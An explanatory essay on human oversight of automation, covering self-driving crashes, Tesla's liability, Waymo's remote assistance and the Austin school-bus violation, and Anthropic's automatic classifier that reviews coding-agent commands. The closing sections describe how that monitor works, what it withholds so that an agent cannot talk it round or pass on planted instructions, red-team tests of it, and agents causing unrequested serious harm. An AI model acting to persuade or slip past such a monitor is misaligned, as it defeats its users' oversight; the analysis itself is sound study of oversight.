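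Not every operator becomes a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when a technician typed in commands too quickly. The display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technician would try again. News reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and because the technicians had almost no means of knowing that anything was wrong.

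After the Tempe crash, as after Three Mile Island, attention quickly turned to the operator. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges. In the later criminal case, one employee was convicted and the company was not charged.

Elish's idea fits less well on the question of control. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and, by the NTSB's estimate, enough time to react. She met the conditions about knowledge and power, two of the four that Ditz and colleagues adopt for effective oversight. Video shows her placing a phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off. If she was watching the show on it, as the investigators concluded, she had planned the distraction before the trip began, which would weaken any argument that monotony had reduced her control over her own conduct.

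In *Death By Uber 4*, Green defends the operator, arguing that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB acknowledged this and still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, listing Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Green also objects that the term "automation complacency" places the fault inside the person's head. This is a fair criticism, because the term sounds like a character flaw but describes something that most people do. Still, Green's argument is a better defense of an operator whose mind wandered than of one who was watching a television show. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, similarly questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the car neither stopped nor alerted them.

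Suppose a different operator had kept her phone in her bag and her eyes on the road, but had been daydreaming for the four seconds that mattered. Herzberg would still have died. It would be harsh to convict that operator, because she failed only at something people cannot do reliably. But Uber would still have switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second person from the car and left the videos unwatched.

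So whether it is fair to blame the operator depends on whether she failed to do something that could be expected of an ordinary person in her seat. An ordinary person can be expected to watch the road most of the time, but not to be perfectly vigilant. Uber's responsibility depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on her at all, given what it knew about its operators. Vasquez can deserve some blame without reducing Uber's share. Her case is a moral crumple zone mainly because only she faced criminal punishment, and much less because she was powerless.

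### Benavides v. Tesla

Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance have faced charges too. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. Criminal law is poorly suited to dividing blame between driver and manufacturer because a criminal court cannot assign percentages of fault the way a civil jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

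On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car's software had detected both the stop sign and the parked vehicle.

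In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026.

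The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a product by the technology of the time it was made. The brief also argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

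Tesla's strongest argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. A camera might have detected that he was looking down, but a warning would not have lifted his foot off the pedal. To prevent this crash, the monitoring would probably have had to work earlier, by teaching him to keep his eyes on the road or by taking Autopilot away from him.

The claim that nobody expected such monitoring is weaker. After a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, killed a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect and respond to a loss of driver engagement. The manufacturers knew about this recommendation, made in 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, though ordinary buyers may not have.

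The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warns that the verdict will discourage innovation, because a maker that adds one safety feature may have to pay for not adding others. That would be a good objection for a feature like an airbag, which protects people without changing how they drive. But Autopilot does much of the driving, which makes it more tempting to reach for a phone. It is reasonable to ask a company that creates this temptation to guard against it, even if a car without driver assistance from the same year had no such safeguard.

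The punitive damages are more open to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and emphasizes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber adds that the award is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a maker whose product meets industry standards. The court could strike out the $200 million and still leave the division of fault in place. That division matters more for oversight, because it makes the maker liable for relying on the driver's attention even when the driver is mostly to blame.

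### How a car monitors its driver

A driver-monitoring system usually has a small infrared camera, which works in the dark, near the steering wheel or dashboard. Software estimates which way the driver's head and eyes are pointing and checks whether the driver is looking at the road, the mirrors or somewhere else. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a warning. Many older systems only detect whether the driver's hands are applying force to the steering wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

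Warnings often escalate from a dashboard message to a sound or vibration. If the driver still does not respond, some cars slow down and stop. Some also have a lockout, which prevents a driver who has ignored repeated warnings from using the assistance again for a while. A lockout can remove help from someone who is driving badly, but it also gives them a reason to respond to the earlier warnings.

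After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera-based monitor that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The earlier camera had only recorded video of Vasquez that someone could review later.

The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in newly approved car models since July 2024 and in every new car since July 2026. The detailed rules focus on long downward glances, such as those at a phone in the driver's lap. The car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. These rules require only a warning, so the car does not have to slow down or lock the driver out of anything. A separate rule requires a drowsiness warning.

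The Tempe data give a rough idea of what a 3.5-second limit can achieve. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so a warning would have sounded with about 2.5 seconds left. To stop in time, she would have had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact, which leaves half a second to look up, see Herzberg and hit the brake. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took 3 seconds to take control after an alert that the driving system was disengaging. That was a single response to a less urgent alert, but it suggests that the warning would have come too late to prevent the collision. It might still have reduced the car's speed at impact.

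Earlier warnings would have had a better chance of working. The 26.5-second glance on the first lap and a 6.9-second glance in the last three minutes would both have set off the monitor. If those warnings had persuaded Vasquez to put the phone away, she would have been watching when Herzberg stepped into the road. A lockout matters more in a private car because the driver, unlike a test operator, usually has no supervisor who can read the reports and intervene.

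But 16 of her 23 glances in those last minutes lasted less than 3 seconds, too short to trigger the warning. A driver can therefore follow a television show in short glances without setting it off. To catch this, a monitor has to add up the time spent looking away over a longer period, which may annoy drivers who are checking their mirrors or looking for a street sign.

It is also unclear how much attention drivers regain when they look back at the road. A camera can confirm that a driver is facing the road, but not that the driver understands what is there. Someone who looks up after a warning has to rebuild a picture of the traffic, which is the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. The NTSB concluded that Uber's gaze alerts and the return of the second operator began to address the company's poor oversight, but this was a judgment about its procedures. To show that such alerts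 restore attention, researchers would have to measure whether drivers notice hazards sooner, not just how often they look up.

### When the car does not notice

Suppose a driver looks down at a phone for eight seconds, low sunlight blinds the driver-monitoring camera, and the car hits someone without first warning the driver to look up. The driver cannot fairly blame the missing warning, because drivers had a duty to watch the road before cars monitored them, and they still have it when the monitoring fails.

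The maker may still be accountable for the missed warning, because it designed the assistance to depend on an attentive driver and chose the camera meant to check for one. A driver who has heard the chime many times may come to assume that silence means nothing is wrong. Automation complacency then extends to the monitor itself, and a better monitor could make the problem worse. Makers can reduce this risk by having the car alert the driver when the camera cannot see, and by switching the assistance off safely if the problem continues.

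In a test vehicle the employer has a further duty, because it sets the working conditions and can review the recordings. Uber's old cameras had recorded Vasquez's earlier glances, but nobody looked at the footage. That failure is easier to blame on the company than a technical fault would be.

For private cars, it may be hard to establish afterward what the monitor did. The EU regulation prohibits distraction and drowsiness systems from keeping more data than they need to operate, and from giving that data to third parties. This protects drivers from constant surveillance by carmakers and insurers, but it also means that a court may have no record of whether the car warned its driver, even when phone records show what the driver was doing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act relieves the person in the seat of responsibility for the driving while an authorized system is in control. With driver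 assistance, the driver stays responsible and may have to prove, without access to the evidence, that the monitor failed.

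## Driverless taxis that ask a remote worker for advice

When a driverless taxi cannot interpret something on the road, it contacts a human worker, who may be thousands of miles away. The worker gives the car information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. This is called *remote assistance*. In January 2026, a remote worker gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer to a question about a school bus, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students.

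### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US cities by February 2026. That month, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Waymo and six other companies how their remote workers operate. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied in a letter dated 17 February.

When a driverless taxi meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it may have to drive around, it sends a request to a pool of remote workers. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed. Software matches the request with a free worker certified for that type of question. The worker answers the question or suggests a path, and the car decides whether to use the reply. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the worker then returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car. The car's software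 keeps working on the problem while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers.

Nobody at Waymo is expected to watch a car for trouble between requests. McNamara rejected Markey's comparison of the workers to airline dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's workers are not on the loop, since they see a car only when it contacts them. This spares them the long, uneventful watching that Uber's test operators had to do. But a car that makes a mistake with high confidence sends no request, so no worker has a chance to correct it.

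The car can also reject advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a route that a cyclist was about to cross, and the car waited until the way was clear.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter, reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A US-based response team handles the hardest tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision. The typical one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds for the American offices and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a worker needs to look at the scene and reply, which is much longer.

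Waymo leaves collision prevention to the car because a few seconds would be far too long to wait for a remote worker. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to a company statement quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), the Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet per second, so there was no time to consult anyone. The remote worker called 911 afterward and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

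In Tesla's reply to Markey, Karen Steakley wrote that the company's remote workers may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. This is meant to let them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a worker can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used this outside training.

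### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a vehicle driven by an automated system passed the bus.

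An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane next to the Waymo. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, as did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none hit anyone.

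Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, traces the problem to a software release in August 2025. Waymo's cars are designed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and started moving again. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behavior. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

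The update stopped the software from treating clearing the way as more important than staying stopped. In January the car committed the same violation for a different reason, when it started moving again after a remote worker answered its question. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It asked what part remote workers played around stopped school buses, and what criteria they or the car used to decide that it could proceed. It also demanded video of any remote assistance in earlier incidents.

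### Which was the check on the other?

The remote worker and the car were meant to check each other. The worker could correct the car's reading of the scene, and the car could reject the worker's advice, so either should have been able to keep the car from moving.

The car had no independent way to catch this mistake, because the worker's answer concerned exactly what the car was uncertain about. Once it accepted that the signals were off, it had no reason to wait. The NTSB has not explained why the car accepted the answer, but Waymo's description of the veto suggests a likely reason. The company says the car is designed to reject *path suggestions* that are unsafe in current conditions, as it did with the cyclist. The worker's "no" was a statement of fact, so it contained no path to reject. If the road ahead was empty, a system that checks for obstacles would also have classed driving on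 as safe, although the law requires drivers to wait even then because a child may run into the road.

It is also unclear why the worker got it wrong, because the NTSB has not published what the worker could see or how long they looked. Four cars had driven past the bus by then, which could have made it seem that the bus wasn't loading. The job makes such mistakes easier to make, because a remote worker joins a scene without knowing what happened earlier, answers within seconds and moves on. Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness.

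Consulting a person turned the car's correct decision into a violation, which can happen whenever a system treats a human answer as final. Some invented numbers show how serious this can be even if the workers are very good. Suppose cars stop and ask this question 1,000 times, the signals are on in 900 of those cases, and workers are right 99 percent of the time. They will wrongly answer "no" in 9 of the 900 cases and correctly answer "no" in 99 of the other 100, for a total of 108 "no" answers. So when a car receives a "no," there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the bus is loading children.

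If a second worker also had to answer "no" independently before the car could move, the chance of error in this example would fall to about 1 in 1,100. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image are likely to make the same mistake. A simpler rule would be for the car to wait until the bus folds its stop arms or drives away. A "no" should need much stronger evidence than a "yes", because mistakenly passing a bus could kill a child, while mistakenly waiting for one causes only a short delay.

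Waymo can't solve this by making its cars less likely to follow people's instructions in general, because they also have to obey police officers who direct traffic. In November 2026 it recalled software to improve how its cars respond to such directions, which can become wrong within seconds. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

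### How many cars can one worker serve?

People who study the control of robots use a measure called *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can attend to:

*fan-out = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention + 1*

If a robot can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is five. While the person helps one robot, the other four work alone, and each in turn needs help just as the person becomes free. The "+ 1" is the robot getting help.

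With 3,000 cars and 70 workers, Waymo has about 43 cars for each worker. The company gives no exact figure for how long a worker spends on each request, so this estimate assumes 30 seconds. For one worker to serve 43 cars, each car must run alone for 42 times 30 seconds, or 21 minutes, between requests. At that rate the workers are always busy, and if the cars send requests more often, the requests pile up faster than the workers can answer them.

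The result depends heavily on the assumption that each request takes 30 seconds. At 10 seconds, each car could ask every 7 minutes, and at one minute, only every 42 minutes. The example also assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road at once, so it overstates the usual load. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 190 miles per car per day, which a taxi averaging 15 mph would cover in less than 13 hours. But not all 70 workers are available for every request. Some are on the response team and may be busy with a collision, and each worker can answer only the types of request they are certified for.

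A real pool of workers also has to stay well below its limit, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and workers who are busy every second can't clear a queue once one forms. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the help, so the exchange in Austin would score well if it was quick and the car needed no further attention.

The fleet has grown since February, and a later NHTSA recall notice covers 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems. With the same 70 workers, there would be about 55 cars per worker, and all the workers would be busy if every car asked for help once every 27 minutes. Waymo expects staffing to grow more slowly than mileage because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. That is plausible, but Waymo keeps the request rate secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close the workers are to their limit on an ordinary day.

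Waymo's remote workers fell behind on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

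Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for oversight because each car may have behaved sensibly by asking for help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that governments need to regulate how companies use remote workers, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

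More workers might not have been enough. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers freed them could matter. A worker who answers requests one at a time from a queue may never see that the first car is stuck behind the third. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this either, since it treats each machine's need for help as separate from the rest.

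### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

Senator Edward J. Markey questioned Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office that draws on their replies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often workers help their vehicles. Waymo was the only company with workers overseas and the only one where a substantial share of the workers had no US driver's license. Delays varied widely, and no federal standard covers them. All the companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this because of what happened in Austin.

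| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

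The finding about secrecy is the most important. Waymo replied that the number of requests would help competitors and reveal little about how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that companies measure these things differently, so the figures could mislead. Both points are reasons to publish the numbers with an explanation. Waymo could report how often a worker's answer changed what a car did, which would show how many requests mattered. It could also report how often those answers were wrong, which would be the most useful figure for judging this kind of oversight.

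Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, that share had fallen to about 6 percent as its software got better at handling them. These figures are only shares, so the total number of remote sessions could have gone up or down.

The criticism of overseas workers is weaker as an explanation of the Austin incident. In his report, Markey asks whether the worker there had a US license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. But the worker was in Michigan, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out, so an image a quarter of a second old would have shown much the same thing. Waymo adds that its overseas workers hold Philippine licenses, train on local road rules and do not handle the most complex emergencies. Markey fairly points out that a foreign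 license doesn't prove that a driver knows American traffic law. A driver from elsewhere might not know the rules for school buses, for example.

Delay matters much more when a remote worker drives the car than when they give it advice. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable threshold for advice. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves just over 4 feet in that time. That is tolerable in many places but not beside a pedestrian, so it is unfortunate that Tesla was one of the two companies that gave no delay figures.

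If the connection fails or a worker does not answer, the companies' vehicles are supposed to reach a safe state on their own, usually by pulling over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the safety of Aurora's trucks should not depend on a reply. Markey objects in his report that this works only if the vehicle can find a safe place without help. This is a good objection, since a vehicle may need help precisely because it is stuck somewhere it cannot safely leave. The fallback also only covers missing answers, so it would not have helped in Austin, where a worker gave a wrong one.

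Waymo's letter also cites a 2025 audit of its remote assistance by TÜV SÜD, a certification company. The auditors visited a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice, including the rule that workers advise and do not drive. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but Waymo's account of it gives no figure for how often workers answer correctly.

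Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers and is drafting legislation to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Waymo's crash record and the recall query

The best argument for Waymo's design is its crash record. By the company's count in February 2026, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and been in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Those miles include the trips on which remote workers gave wrong answers, so such a large advantage would be hard to explain if bad advice had often led to serious crashes. The record also supports leaving collision avoidance to the car, as does the Santa Monica crash, in which Waymo estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child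 at about 14 mph.

But passing a school bus rarely causes a crash, so a crash record can look excellent while violations continue. The Austin school district found the violations because its buses carry cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reported that the district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year to mid-January. Four of these came after the software update. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, according to Blad.

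Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed most of the more than 7,000 violations that Austin had cited. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. The raw counts don't show which is safer because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison must account for how often each meets a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in its December letter.

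The police also make a comparison that is harder for Waymo to dismiss: about 98 percent of people who got a citation in the first semester did not get a second one. A human driver who pays a fine usually learns from it. Waymo's cars share the same software and pool of workers, so they are in some ways a single driver with two dozen violations. Sharing software and workers should also make Waymo better at learning, since one good correction can reach every car within days.

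On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall had solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused the incidents, and its explanation of the one on 12 January will presumably have to include the remote worker's answer of "no."

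Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holiday, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman notes that Atlanta's reports depended on people happening to see a violation.

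As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only a preliminary report and had not named a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January, the board expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The final report will probably include recommendations, but the board cannot force anyone to adopt them.

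### Who has had to answer

No public document from the investigation names the worker or reports any punishment. Waymo's general policy is that a worker who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before taking live requests again. Two days after the preliminary account came out, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the board had not determined that. The worker did make an error, but Waymo decided that one person's answer would be enough to send the car past the bus. If the public accepts the headline's account, the worker could become a moral crumple zone without ever being publicly named.

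Waymo supervises its overseas workers partly through vendors, and nobody has said publicly whether a vendor employed the worker in Michigan. The NTSB lists Waymo and the school district as parties to its investigation, but no vendor. NHTSA's December letter defines "Waymo" to include its contractors, so the company has to answer for what they did and cannot refer the regulator to someone else.

Nearly all the formal demands have gone to Waymo. It owns the cars, so the Austin police mail the citations to it. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and on 24 November 2025 Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, and by January the district was considering legal action. The largest penalty mentioned in NHTSA's December letter, about $139 million, is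 for failing to answer the agency's questions, and Waymo could avoid it by replying fully and on time.

The software can be recalled, but it cannot be questioned or fined. Koopman observes that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their license, while Waymo had faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He suggests a system like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend operations or keep its cars out of the places where they repeatedly make mistakes. The points would count against Waymo whether the software or a worker had made the mistake, so the company would have the same reason to prevent both kinds.

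## Coding agents and the move from human approval to automatic review

A coding agent writes and changes software for a programmer. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, and a single bad command can delete a database or publish a password. The usual safeguard was to make the agent ask the user for approval before acting. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews most commands. In test results Anthropic published, that model reviewed commands far better than people did.

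### What an approval prompt asks of the user

Suppose a programmer asks the agent why a test keeps failing. The agent reads some files without asking for permission, because reading changes nothing. Then it needs to run a command. The software around the model shows the command on the screen and waits for the programmer to allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. Another prompt may appear a few seconds later.

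The pause leaves enough time to judge each command, but the programmer may run out of attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

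A programmer using a coding agent instructs it, benefits from its work and oversees it. Every refusal therefore delays the programmer's own work, and a programmer who wrote a vague instruction may not notice that the agent has understood it differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organizations give oversight to someone who does not benefit from approving the output. A large company can do that, but a programmer working alone has no one else to give the job to.

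Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that so many users have turned the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled altogether.

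### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

While manual approval was still the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits changed as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

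Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the change, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data because the interruption rate nearly doubled, but users still left more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

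Interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. Users who see every command can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn off the prompts, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. In 32 percent of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

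Interviews also suggest that developers rarely monitor coding agents while the agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users in the summer of 2025 and found that most of their oversight came before or after a task. Beforehand, they set limits on the agent and planned the work with it, often splitting the job into small pieces. Afterward, they reviewed the code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who leave an agent running for hours may behave differently.

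The interviews do fit another of Anthropic's figures. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They are clearly reading the plans, though they may reject some for reasons of taste.

Experienced users seem to practice a different kind of oversight, which isn't necessarily weaker for code quality but is weaker for commands that nobody can undo. The agent may not follow even a good plan, and a review afterward cannot bring back a deleted database. Interrupting doesn't help much either, because a deletion can finish before the user has read the command.

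Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for routine actions, but it doesn't rule out requiring approval for irreversible ones. In a separate sample of agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. If software could reliably identify these, a person would need to approve about one action in 125.

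### The test with one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare human review with automatic review. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

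Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action and either allows or blocks it, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

It follows that 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 by neither. A tired person is therefore a poor backup for the classifier, since having a tester also review every command would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

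Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, because each met only one dangerous command and Anthropic does not report whether its timing was random. People who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

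Anthropic designed this test and sells the product that performed better in it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer looking after a real database would probably do better than they did. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The gap is still large enough that the classifier probably does better than people who click through prompts out of habit, but the test is much weaker evidence that it does better than a careful person. Anthropic's engineers concede that for someone who carefully checks every action, the change is "arguably a regression."

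Anthropic also has data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This evidence is harder to interpret because a model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

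Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks used to measure this, which makes it less likely that the company had only patched the examples it was given.

### What the classifier receives

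The agent can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, before they take effect. Its first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.

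The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholding the results keeps out hostile instructions planted in a web page or file. These limits also give the classifier some of the independence that a second system needs to be useful. However, the classifier in Anthropic's engineering account is a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

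If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up, because so much information has been left out.

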